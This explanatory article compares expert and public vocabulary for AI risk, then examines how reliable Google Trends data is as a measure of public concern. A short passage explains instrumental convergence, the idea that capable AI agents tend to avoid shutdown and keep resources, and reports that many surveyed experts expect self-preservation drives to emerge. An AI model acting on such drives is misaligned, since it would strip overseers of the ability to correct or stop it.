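# How the public and experts talk about AI risk, and what the difference means for risk communication

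## What do experts and the public call the dangers of AI?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will harm one person (a chatbot gives bad medical advice), a whole line of work, or everyone alive. Researchers, AI companies and governments discuss the larger dangers in technical terms such as misalignment, loss of control and existential risk. Most other people ask whether AI will take their jobs, take over the world or kill everyone. Risk communication is the study and practice of telling people about dangers so that they can judge them for themselves. For AI, it starts from this difference in vocabulary.

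In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota who shared these worries, pictured self-driving trucks on the interstate at all hours and then brought up the film *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody".

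### Expert terms and everyday questions

Each of the main expert terms has an everyday question that comes close to it.

| Expert term | Meaning | Nearest everyday question |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | An AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend | Will AI turn against us? |
| Loss of control | People can no longer correct or stop an AI system | Will AI take over the world? |
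| Existential risk | The risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects | Will AI kill everyone? |
| Superintelligence | AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks | Will AI become smarter than us? |
| P(doom) | A person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as extinction | Are we doomed? |

The experts' term "misalignment" and the public's phrase "turn against us" are close in meaning, but translating either into the other loses something. A video service might train a system to keep people watching, and the system might end up recommending whatever makes them angry. That is misalignment without hostility. The phrase "turn against us" leaves out ordinary cases like this one and implies an enemy. But a person who asks whether AI will turn against us is asking about harm, and "misalignment" means only a mismatch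 of aims, which may be harmless.

"Takeover" implies an agent with intentions, as does "rogue," but "loss of control" does not. Control could be lost if people passed one decision after another to systems they only half understood, until nobody could switch the systems off without also stopping payments or hospitals. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned leaders against a "handover" of society to AI, a word that makes humans the ones who act. Experts treat an AI takeover as the extreme form of loss of control, so the everyday question about AI taking over does refer to something they worry about. But "loss of control" leaves out who ends up in charge, and it can suggest a brief emergency, like a car skidding.

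The everyday question "Will AI kill everyone?" is too narrow to describe existential risk. It covers extinction but misses futures in which people survive with no chance of ever recovering their freedom or their prospects. But the expert term can be misunderstood, since in ordinary English "existential" is associated with philosophy or with companies about to go bankrupt. The researchers and executives who signed a well-known one-sentence statement in May 2023 avoided the term. They wrote, in words anyone can follow, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

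Everyday questions about AI risk also tend to use the word "will". A typical example is *Will AI harm humans?*, the headline of a 2026 CBS News poll report. It invites a yes or no answer, and "harm" could mean anything from job loss to human extinction. Experts who speak of existential risk, however, are usually claiming only that such a catastrophe could happen. P(doom) is a half-joking attempt to express that possibility as a number, and experts' estimates range from effectively zero to 99 per cent. These estimates are less precise than they look, because "doom" has no fixed meaning and the question often doesn't specify a date.

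"Smarter than us" is a looser term than "superintelligence," which experts use for a system that far outperforms humans at nearly everything. Computers have beaten people at chess for decades, and nobody in the field calls a chess program superintelligent. "Smarter" also tends to suggest consciousness and a will, because the smart things people know are other people, but the expert term requires neither.

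"AI safety" is probably the phrase most likely to mislead, because both groups use it but often mean different things. To a parent or a school, safe AI is a chatbot that will not coach a child in self-harm. To many researchers, AI safety is a field centered on whether humanity keeps control of its machines and survives. Two voters who both want "more AI safety" may therefore want quite different laws. A company that calls its chatbot safe may be right that it won't harm a child, without having shown anything about the risk to human survival.

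### Frames and salience

In the study of media and public opinion, a frame is the choice of what a text presents as the problem, its cause, the party responsible and the remedy. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts and asked, among other things, for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that the pressing risk was not "evil AI destroying humanity" but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". The culprit is AI itself in the first phrase and companies in the second, so the remedy changes too, from research into controlling machines to rules for companies.

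Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things people are thinking about or consider important. Theusch knows the *Terminator* story and thinks people relate to it, but names job losses, including in truck driving, as the number one concern, so jobs are the more salient issue for Theusch. Salience is easy to confuse with agreement. When a pollster reads out "keeping AI under human control" and eight in ten people call it very important, they are endorsing a goal the pollster named, and may not have been thinking about it beforehand.

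### Experts who do not know the expert terms

Experts don't consistently use the terms in the left-hand column of the table, nor does everyone else consistently use those in the right. Pollsters ask the public about human control, executives talk about handovers, and many people who build AI for a living are barely familiar with the vocabulary of AI safety.

Field's survey is the best evidence for that last point. Field emailed 1,090 people who had at least a year's experience in a machine-learning role or a peer-reviewed publication, and 111 (about 10 per cent) took part. Most of the people emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Academics made up 66 per cent of the sample, people in industry 16 per cent and AI safety researchers 9 per cent. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the work. Participants rated how well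 they knew four machine-learning concepts and four AI safety concepts on a five-step scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

In AI safety, *instrumental convergence* is the tendency of capable agents to pursue certain subgoals whatever their main goal is. A system that runs a warehouse and one that proves theorems will both do their jobs worse if someone switches them off or takes away their computers. Avoiding shutdown and keeping resources therefore help with almost any goal, so capable agents tend to do both even if no one programs them to. *Scalable oversight* covers methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their human supervisors. For example, a second AI system can point out likely errors in a long program so that a human reviewer has less to check.

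In Field's survey, 63 per cent of all the experts were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 58 per cent with scalable oversight and 33 per cent with the alignment problem, meaning that they had never heard of the concept or had only heard of it. Some of this is ordinary specialisation, since 41 per cent were also unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a statistical tool that machine-learning courses teach. Field's abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and 37 per cent knew it at least a little.

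Some experts held roughly the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. Of the experts surveyed, 51 per cent agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Since 63 per cent did not know the term, the two groups must overlap.

Field also found that experts who knew AI safety concepts worried more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23, where 0 is no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research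 than from disagreement with it.

The survey does not establish that familiarity with AI safety makes people more concerned about AI risk. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so concern could produce familiarity just as easily as the reverse. The sample also includes a small group of safety researchers, whose work makes them both familiar with the terms and concerned about the risks. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Pooling these groups will produce some correlation even if no one ever changed their mind by learning a term. The numbers are also small. Only 23 per cent of respondents, about 25 people, knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and the 15 per cent of them who trusted the off switch amount to roughly four people.

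One part of the survey could in principle have shown cause, because Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but too little to distinguish from chance. This is not strong evidence against Field's suggestion, because only 87 people reached this part, about 22 per text, and reading an excerpt for five minutes does not make someone familiar with the literature.

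People who know AI well still disagree about its dangers, which suggests that unfamiliarity is not the main source of disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into conclusions and supporting premises. They paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones by other speakers, and 82 per cent of the 9,182 pairs were contradictory. One pair came from Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled. Both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast its capabilities will advance and whether people could recover from a failure.

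About 40 per cent of the definitional premises that Koçak and colleagues identified in podcast guests' arguments were never stated, so a listener new to the subject would often have had to guess what the words meant. Podcast guests are hardly a fair sample of experts, and language models inferred the unstated premises, though two human coders checked the output for thirty speakers.

### Changing the word in a survey

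A survey of 2,000 Americans, reported in 2019, was an early test of whether the choice of word changes what the public thinks. Most people had not yet used a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent one of four terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and asked which of ten technologies used it. The technologies included virtual assistants, Google Search, driverless cars and industrial robots.

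Respondents associated "AI", "automation" and "robotics" with different machines. The term they saw made a statistically significant difference for nine of the ten items, even after a correction for running ten tests at once. The exception was social robots that interact with people. After the researchers adjusted for how long each person took, respondents who saw "automation" ticked about one more item than those who saw "AI", and those who saw "robotics" ticked about half an item fewer.

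Different terms did not necessarily lead people to favour different policies. In another experiment in the same survey, the researchers varied whether the question said that AI, robots, or both should be "carefully managed". About 82 per cent of Americans agreed, and the wording had no detectable effect. Capability did seem to matter. On a five-point scale, support for developing "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outdo a typical person at almost all paid work, was 0.24 points lower than support for developing AI. This modest gap reflects a different technology as well as a different name.

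### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order changes no statute, imposes no obligations on private parties and carries no penalty.

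Section 3 of the order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints in full, defines "Super Intelligence" as federal law already defines "artificial intelligence". The definition covers roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives people have set, including a program that suggests films. In the industry, however, the term typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella notes. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, but only Congress can put one into law.

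Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since at least July 2025 and preferred "genius", according to Hendrix (2026) in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*. The White House justified the change to "super intelligence" by saying that the old name suggests mere imitation of human intelligence, according to a fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Critics such as Simon Coghlan, a digital ethics lecturer cited in The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, object that the new name exaggerates what current systems can do.

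The new term has not caught on widely. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Google users in all fifty states searched for the old term more than the new one in the month to late November, according to The Daily Beast's *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum*. Harry Enten, the CNN analyst who made the comparison, thinks the new label could backfire, because 88 per cent of Americans in a September poll were worried about AI becoming smarter than humans. This is a guess, since the poll did not cover the name.

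The Census Bureau has accidentally run something like the 2019 experiment in its regular survey, which asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Since 19 October 2026, the question has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In the first round with the new wording, "do not know" answers rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent, while "yes" barely moved, from 24.6 to 24.2 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The name's own effect is unknown, although confusion over it is the obvious explanation for the rise. The Bureau rewrote the question's examples at the same time, replacing ones like "voice recognition" with ones like "virtual SI agents for customer service", and had no group of firms still answering the old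 question.

The double meaning of "superintelligence" already makes policy proposals ambiguous. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. In the expert sense, the ban would apply to systems far beyond human ability, but in the executive order's sense it would also cover film recommendations. The industry usually writes the term as one word and the order writes it as two with capitals, a difference that readers can see but listeners can't hear.

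## What can search data measure, and where do they mislead?

Search records are a natural place to look for the public's vocabulary on AI, because people choose their own words when they search, whereas pollsters choose the wording of survey questions. Since people usually search with nobody watching, the records can also reveal things they keep from pollsters. Moon and Barlev (2026), in a tutorial for psychologists, note that Barack Obama received fewer votes in 2008 than earlier elections would have predicted in US regions with more searches for racist slurs. By that estimate, racism lost Obama about 4 per cent of the popular vote, an effect that polls had largely missed.

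The usual source of search data is Google Trends, a free website that charts interest in a word or phrase as far back as 2004. Its charts show shares of all searches, estimated from a sample, though they look like counts. For phrases that few people type, the charts can be almost pure noise.

### How Google Trends computes a score

Google first draws a random sample, since processing every search would take too long. The sample is about 10 per cent of searches in the chosen place and period, according to Silk, in *Bondi attacker search data is static, not a conspiracy*. Google drops repeated searches by the same person within a short time, along with searches that contain apostrophes or other special characters. It then divides the number of searches for the phrase by the number of all searches in that place and month (or week, or day). The month with the highest share scores 100, and every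 other month gets a score in proportion, rounded to a whole number:

score = 100 × (the phrase's share of searches that month) ÷ (its highest monthly share in the period)

The invented figures below show how this works for a phrase such as "AI risk".

| Month | Searches for the phrase | All searches | Share | Score in a chart ending in February | Score in a chart ending in March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
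| January | 50 | 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 100 | 50 |
| February | 60 | 1,500,000 | 0.004% | 80 | 40 |
| March | 150 | 1,500,000 | 0.010% | – | 100 |

From January to February, the number of searches for the phrase rises by 20 per cent, but its score falls from 100 to 80 because searches for everything else grew faster. One journalist could accurately report growing interest from the counts while another accurately reported a decline from the scores. A new peak in March then halves the scores for January and February, although the searches made in those months have not changed. A score therefore means little without the dates of the chart it came from.

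Google shows a score of 0 when the number of searches is below an undisclosed privacy threshold, so a 0 doesn't mean that nobody searched. A tiny share that clears the threshold appears as "<1". Rounding also hides a lot of detail when one week scores far above the rest. If a big news story pushes one week to 100 and ordinary weeks score 1 or 2, the true values behind a 1 and a 2 might be 1.4 and 1.6, or much further apart.

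Google Trends scales each phrase that a user looks up separately so that its peak is 100. "AI risk" and "AI jobs" can therefore both peak at 100 on separate charts even if people search for one much more often than the other. Users can compare up to five phrases on a common scale by requesting them together, but the rarer ones may then round down to almost zero.

### Why rare phrases give unreliable charts

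Google draws a new sample of searches every day, according to Moon and Barlev, or for every query, according to Silk. Either way, someone who repeats a query a week later will get somewhat different numbers.

Sampling error matters little for a common phrase but can badly distort the figures for a rare one. If people search for a phrase 10,000 times in a week, a 10 per cent sample will contain about 1,000 of those searches, and chance will typically shift that figure by about 30, or 3 per cent. If they search for it 100 times, the sample will contain about 10, and chance will typically shift that figure by about 3, or 30 per cent. Chance has then probably inflated the figure for the highest week, which is scored 100 and sets the scale for all the others.

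Google also adds small random variations to the data to protect privacy, which are most visible for rarely searched terms. After the terror attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, social media users shared charts that seemed to show people in Israel and Iran searching for an attacker's name beforehand. Google told Silk that spikes for such a rare term may not reflect any actual searches.

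Moon and Barlev tested how well repeated downloads agree by requesting the same data on six different days. They looked up the phrase "I'm sad" and Google's broader category for sadness, by day and by week, for each US state and for the whole country. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between dates rather than differences between downloads. It is 1 if every download gives the same chart and close to 0 if one download doesn't help predict the next.

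For data without any zeros, agreement between downloads averaged 0.95, and the worst case was 0.82. With up to 10 per cent zeros, the average fell to 0.73. With more than half zeros, it was 0.06, so a second download would show a practically unrelated chart. These figures come from searches about sadness and are only a guide to AI phrases, but the cause is low search volume, whatever the subject. A week that shows 0 in one download can also have a high score in another.

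Search data can also be unreliable for broad economic subjects. *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models* (2021) reports a correlation as low as 0.496 between two samples of search data for a relatively popular topic in economics.

People rarely search for expert phrases about AI. Most of the machine-learning experts in Field's survey were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", so few members of the public are likely to be typing it into Google. *SignalAudit-QD* (Rafe, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) collected monthly US search scores for 20 AI-related terms. Between 2014 and 2019, eight of the terms had zeros in at least half of the months, and several of those had zeros in every month. Some terms were probably too new to register, since the list included words from the generative-AI boom. But weekly figures for a single state would contain even more zeros than these national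 monthly ones.

Google Trends data are also inconsistent over time. In *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025) found that zeros in their collection of flu-related searches rose by 40 per cent at the start of 2024. They also warn that scores from before and after January 2022 are not directly comparable, because Google changed its sampling then. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a long chart comparing interest in AI before and after its release usually includes data from both sides of the January 2022 change.

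Researchers can reduce the noise by using monthly instead of weekly data, averaging data downloaded on several days, or pooling phrases such as "AI risk", "AI risks" and "AI danger". Pooling is a particular problem for anyone studying vocabulary, because the combined score doesn't show which of the words people used.

### Keywords, topics and other Google figures

A Trends user can look up either a keyword or a topic. A keyword covers every search that contains its words, in any order and alongside other words. The keyword *AI risk* therefore includes a bank employee's search for "credit risk AI software". Quotation marks restrict the keyword to the exact phrase, but a search for "AI risk assessment template" still counts, and the user can't tell why people searched for the phrase.

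A topic is a bundle of searches that Google judges to be about the same thing, including misspellings and other languages. The OECD's AI observatory uses topics for this reason, according to its methodological note *Google Trends Data*. Google does not publish what each bundle contains. Moon and Barlev found that the topic for weather left out the Spanish words for it, and that the topic for lions, the animal, included searches for Apple's Lion operating system. A topic can be a better measure of interest in AI across countries, but it can't show whether people say "superintelligence" or "smarter than us".

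News reports often treat several other Google products as if they were the same thing as Trends.

| Product | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Google Trends | A phrase's share of searches, scaled to a peak of 100 | The number of searches |
| Keyword Planner | An estimated monthly number of searches, for advertisers | Whether the phrase is gaining or losing share |
| Autocomplete | Suggested endings for a search that someone has begun to type | A ranking of the most common questions |
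| Trending Now | Searches that are surging at the moment | The most common searches |
| Year in Search | Searches that grew fastest over the year | The most common searches |

Google Trends does not report counts, so a claim such as "50,000 people a month ask whether AI will take over" has to come from an advertising tool or a similar estimate. Autocomplete draws on real searches, but Google adapts it to the user's location and earlier searches and removes any suggestions that break its policies. A screenshot of alarming suggestions for "will AI…" is therefore weak evidence of what the public asks most. The suggestions may also affect the search data, since people can accept Google's wording instead of typing their own.

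Trending Now gives rough counts, in bands such as "100K+", but Google keeps them for only seven days, so Urman, Hannák and Baumann (2026) built their own archive, described in *GoogleTrendArchive*. Google asks people not to call the entries in its annual lists "most searched", because a question that goes from almost nothing to a few thousand searches can rank above one that millions of people ask every year.

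### The unexplained jump of 2025

On 5 June 2025, search interest in "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply. It stayed high until 1 August, then fell back to its earlier trend of steady growth on 2 August. On a chart, the increase looked like a sudden rise in public awareness of the dangers of AI.

The timing doesn't support an early guess that officials and consultants were searching because of a European Commission consultation on the rules for high-risk AI systems. The consultation opened on 6 June, a day after searches jumped, and ran for six weeks, until mid-July. News coverage is not a good fit either, because interest in a story usually fades gradually, and this interest stopped overnight.

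Such abrupt shifts suggest automated searches or a change in Google's data. Google acknowledges that some automated searches stay in Trends. An earlier version of its help page explained that Google may keep them because removing them would reveal to the senders that it had detected them. The current version says they remain only "in very rare cases". Rare phrases would be the easiest to distort, since even a small program could search for them more often than people do.

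Google's own AI features are another possible cause. AI Mode, its conversational search, breaks one question into many smaller searches and runs them at once. Google says it filters these out of Trends, along with the searches behind AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary results. Assertive Media, a marketing agency, doubts that the filter catches everything, because its charts for "seo" (search engine optimisation) and other terms rose sharply as AI Mode spread. The agency offers little evidence beyond the timing. Unfiltered searches from AI Mode would not explain the drop in August, because its use kept growing, to more than 75 million people a day after an expansion later in 2025, according to Gadget Hacks. Google's assurance covers only its own products, so AI agents from other companies could still have contributed.

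Google Trends itself can also produce errors. Moon and Barlev once saw nearly every term they checked spike or collapse on 30 October 2023, but the anomaly was gone when they downloaded the data again. *Correcting the Signal*, a blog post by TickerTrends, a company that sells search data, describes simultaneous surges in unrelated terms in October of a later year. Muindi reports in *‘Science policy’ Google searches spiked in 2025. What does that mean?* that searches for the phrase rose steeply from August 2025 and stayed high until the end of the year, but cannot explain why.

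The cause of the June jump is still unknown. Charting unrelated specialist phrases over the same dates would be a useful check. If they also rose on 5 June and fell on 2 August, the jump would be an artifact of the data rather than a result of what people thought about AI.

### From searches to beliefs

Search data, even when accurate, don't show why people searched. Someone who types "Will AI take over the world" could be a frightened parent, a pupil with an essay to write or someone who has just watched a film. Google says that Trends is no substitute for a poll, and that a spike means only that many people are searching for a topic "for some unspecified reason".

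Google Flu Trends used 45 search queries to predict flu outbreaks before doctors' reports came in. It did well at first but later lost accuracy, in part because news of an outbreak led healthy people to look up symptoms. Search data on AI is at least as exposed to this problem. If a newspaper runs a story about "rogue AI" and its readers then search for the phrase, those searches reflect the story's reach, so citing them as evidence that the public was already worried would be circular.

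People also turn to search engines mainly when they have a problem. Moon and Barlev report that in Britain, searches about negative emotions such as boredom and sadness tracked what people told pollsters they felt, while searches about happiness and optimism did not. Someone who expects AI to turn out fine has little reason to search for anything about it. Worry is therefore likely to be overrepresented in search data, even if every worried search is sincere.

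The safest conclusion from a rise in searches is that a subject has become more salient. To conclude that people are more worried about it, researchers need to check the searches against another measure, usually a survey. This check was a good one for boredom in Britain, where searches had a correlation of 0.85 with regular polling over a long period. Yet searches in the boredom topic rose to more than ten standard deviations above their average on 5 June 2023, when "ennui" was the answer to Wordle, the New York Times word puzzle.

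There is far less evidence for AI. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (Rafe and Das, 2026) combined 20 AI search terms into a single index and compared it with Pew Research Center surveys that asked Americans how much they had heard about AI. The correlation between the index and the "heard a lot" answer was 0.57, but it was based on only three points in time.

Three data points can easily produce a correlation of 0.57. Suppose the survey result goes from 1 to 2 to 3 while the search index goes from 1 to 3 to 2. The correlation is 0.5, even though the survey result rose between the last two surveys and the search index fell. If searches and survey answers were unrelated, three points would still give a correlation of 0.57 or stronger, positive or negative, about 61 per cent of the time. The correlation would have to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

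Rafe and Das present the comparison as a descriptive check and do not use it in their model. Even a perfect match would only have linked searches to hearing about AI, and people can hear a lot about AI without fearing it.

Comparisons between places need similar care. If the states with the most searches for "AI jobs" also showed the most support for regulating AI, the people searching would not necessarily be the ones who wanted regulation. Google Trends describes populations, so it can't show which opinions the same person holds.

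### When people ask a chatbot instead

A question typed into ChatGPT leaves no trace in Google Trends. In *From Search to GenAI Queries*, Ben-Zion, Michaeli and Finkelstein (2026) looked for this effect in physics, where student searches follow the school year. Between the academic years 2022–23 and 2024–25, worldwide search interest fell by 28 per cent for kinetic energy and by 40 per cent for Newton's laws of motion. The peaks and holiday dips still came at the same times of year, so students were apparently still studying the subject but looking things up elsewhere.

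The score is a share of searches, so it could also have fallen because other kinds of searches grew. Ben-Zion and colleagues therefore checked Wikipedia, which reports actual page views, and found that views of most of the same subjects had fallen too. That makes a real decline more likely, though Google's AI summaries could have reduced visits to Wikipedia without anyone opening a chatbot.

The link between chatbot use and falling searches is plausible but loose. Ben-Zion and colleagues compared interest in ChatGPT for science across five countries. India had the most, yet its searches for kinetic energy fell by only 18 per cent, against 46 per cent in Brazil. US searches for kinetic energy fell by 3 per cent, while those for Newton's laws fell by 36 per cent. No single correction could undo such uneven changes, and one that worked for physics homework might not suit questions about AI risk.

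Changes in search engines and in how people use them can also affect search data. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* found that, in March 2025, longer searches and questions produced an AI summary more often, and that people who saw a summary were more likely to end their session there. Someone who asks Google whether AI will take over the world may now stop after reading one answer, when they might once have tried several other searches. Rogers (2025) reports in *Year in Search 2025* that people have also begun to phrase searches more conversationally. That could raise the score for a full question such as "will AI take my job" and lower the score for "AI jobs", even if the number of worried people stays the same.

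Conversations in AI Mode may also affect the total. Gadget Hacks points out that Google has not said whether its overall search figures count each follow-up question as a new search. If Trends does count them, they increase the total that Google divides by, and the score of any phrase whose searches don't grow as fast as that total will gradually fall.

The move to chatbots probably changes who searches Google for answers about AI, as well as how many people do. People who use chatbots can ask them whether AI will take their jobs, while people who avoid chatbots will keep asking Google. The two groups may well feel differently about AI, so the remaining searches could become less representative of the public, even if there are still enough of them to produce a steady chart.

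## What do people search for when AI worries them?

Before ChatGPT came out, Americans' searches about AI mostly followed technology news. Brookings' *Views of AI, robots, and automation based on internet search data* matches US searches from April 2017 to April 2018 with events from around the same dates. Search interest in robots was highest in January 2018, during the Consumer Electronics Show. It peaked again in March, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Interest in privacy was steady until news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a data analysis firm, had obtained Facebook users' data without their consent.

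Search peaks are easy to match to the wrong events because there is AI news every week. Brookings links one of the highest peaks for AI, in April 2018, to the European Union's plan for an AI research hub. Americans seem unlikely to have looked that up in large numbers. Another possible cause is Facebook chief Mark Zuckerberg's testimony before Congress the same month.

The search terms were also neutral, and Brookings acknowledges that they show interest in a subject but not whether that interest is favourable. Researchers have since tried to measure worry more directly by using phrases that name a danger, such as "AI extinction" or "will AI take my job", but their results depend heavily on the phrases they chose.

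### Extinction, suicide and regulation

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared worldwide search interest in three phrases from August 2021 to September 2025. The paper argues that campaigns should start from everyday harms rather than extinction. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk.

| Phrase | Rose with | Barely moved with |
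|---|---|---|
| "AI extinction" | The one-sentence statement on extinction (May 2023); a smaller peak in August 2025 | The Bletchley Park summit on AI safety (November 2023) |
| "AI suicide" | News of the deaths of a Belgian man (April 2023), 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III (October 2024) and 16-year-old Adam Raine (August 2025) | – |
| "AI regulation" | The Raine story (late August 2025) | The 2023 statement, the summit, and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development |

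Trippenbach and colleagues treat the August 2025 peak in searches for "AI extinction" as a side effect of the Raine story, but their dates don't quite fit. Their chart's caption puts the peak in mid-August. Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a statement from the parents' side of the case. The New York Times and NBC News were the first to report the lawsuit, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. A mid-August peak would have come before most people had heard of Adam Raine.

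The error may be only in the caption, since the paper's main text dates the rise in searches for "AI regulation" to late August, which fits the timing of the lawsuit. Google Trends plots one point per week on a chart of this length, and the week of the lawsuit began on 24 August. That date is easy to misread on a four-year axis. Daily figures for August would show when searches rose.

If the peak really came in mid-August, it needs another explanation. It could be another story linking chatbots to suicide, such as the study Fortune (2025) also describes, in which researchers posing as 13-year-olds got ChatGPT to write suicide letters. A fault in the data is also possible, since searches for "science policy" began to climb that August too, for no known reason. Even if the dates match, the chart can't show whether the same people looked up both Raine's death and extinction.

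The low line for "AI extinction" is also weak evidence that people don't care about extinction, because few people who are afraid that AI will kill them would use that phrase. A European who wanted to know about regulation might have searched for "AI Act", the name of the EU's law, and the chart would have missed that search. Trippenbach and colleagues call the Trends data "illustrative but limited". A year after their chart ends, a warning about extinction did prompt people to search Google.

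### "Will AI kill us all?"

In September 2026, searches for "will AI kill us all?" rose by more than 5,000 per cent from the previous month, according to Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?*, which cites Google Trends. The rise came amid publicity about a warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic.

The figure of more than 5,000 per cent is probably a label rather than a measurement. According to Google's help page *Find related searches*, Trends shows the word "Breakout" instead of a percentage when searches for a term have grown by more than 5,000 per cent. Anyone who converts the label back into a number gets the same figure, however much searches actually grew. Hindustan Times' *UK sees spike in Google Searches for emergency supplies, bunker-building* gives that figure for "emergency candles" and "how to build a bunker",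 after the British government advised households in October to prepare for three days of disruption.

A 5,000 per cent rise multiplies a number by 51, whether searches go from 20 to 1,020 or from 20,000 to 1,020,000. The percentage alone doesn't show whether a few hundred people were curious or there was a national panic. If hardly anyone searched for a phrase in August, very few new searches are enough to produce a rise that large.

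Rounding adds to the uncertainty. Suppose the phrase scores 1 in August and 51 in September on a Trends chart. The unrounded August score could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, and the September score anything from 50.5 to 51.5.

smallest possible growth = 50.5 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 34-fold

largest possible growth = 51.5 ÷ 0.5 = 103-fold

The same two scores could therefore represent a rise of about 3,300 per cent or 10,200 per cent, even before accounting for sampling error. If the August score were 0, the percentage rise could not be calculated, because that would require dividing by zero.

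Searches for a term can rise quickly and still be relatively few. Cawley (2026), in *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA*, reported that searches for "super intelligence," Trump's new name for AI, tripled in October. A later CNN analysis, reported by The Daily Beast, found that people in every state still searched more for the old name.

News reports that don't depend on Google's sampling also describe a change in September, which makes a pure data error like the one suspected in June 2025 unlikely. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* mentions two parents who approached Representative Josh Gottheimer at a school-age hockey game to ask "What is going on?", and a Miami pastor whose congregation raised AI at Bible study. Nate Soares, who has warned about extinction for years, said the message "never broke containment until now". These are anecdotes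 from reporters who were looking for alarm.

It is less clear that "kill us all" was the public's own phrase. *Will AI kill us all?* (Doyle, 2026) recounts that Coxon had written in a post on X that people building AI believed it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Axios and The American Conservative ran similar headlines that month, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) and *Will AI Kill Us All?*. Anyone who half remembered a headline and typed it into Google would have added to the surge. A general shift towards searching in full sentences may have contributed a little, but Rogers puts the 2025 growth in searches beginning "How do I" at 25 per cent, far too small to explain this surge.

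Independent en Español also links fear of AI to a 1,026 per cent rise in searches for "what do you need to survive" and to rises of more than 500 per cent in searches for water purification tablets and stone tools. None of those phrases mentions AI, and people also buy water purification tablets for camping. The article draws on a report by Nibble, a learning app whose makers benefit if people feel they lack practical knowledge. Even that report describes the searches less as a sign of panic than as a sign that people are realising how much they don't know.

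### Why Wyoming came first

In November 2026, The News International's *AI anxiety rankings* reported on a study that compared 47 AI-related phrases and ranked the US states by how often people searched for them. VIP-Grinders, which researches online betting, carried out the study using search volumes from Google Ads Keyword Planner. It has also ranked the states by searches for aliens, according to North Forty News' *Colorado Leads Nation in Searches for Aliens and UFOs, Study Finds* (2026).

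"AI in healthcare" came first by a wide margin, with about 21,400 searches a month, or more than a fifth of the study's national total of 1.13 million a year. It isn't obviously a sign of worry, since a nursing student writing an essay or a hospital manager shopping for software might search for it.

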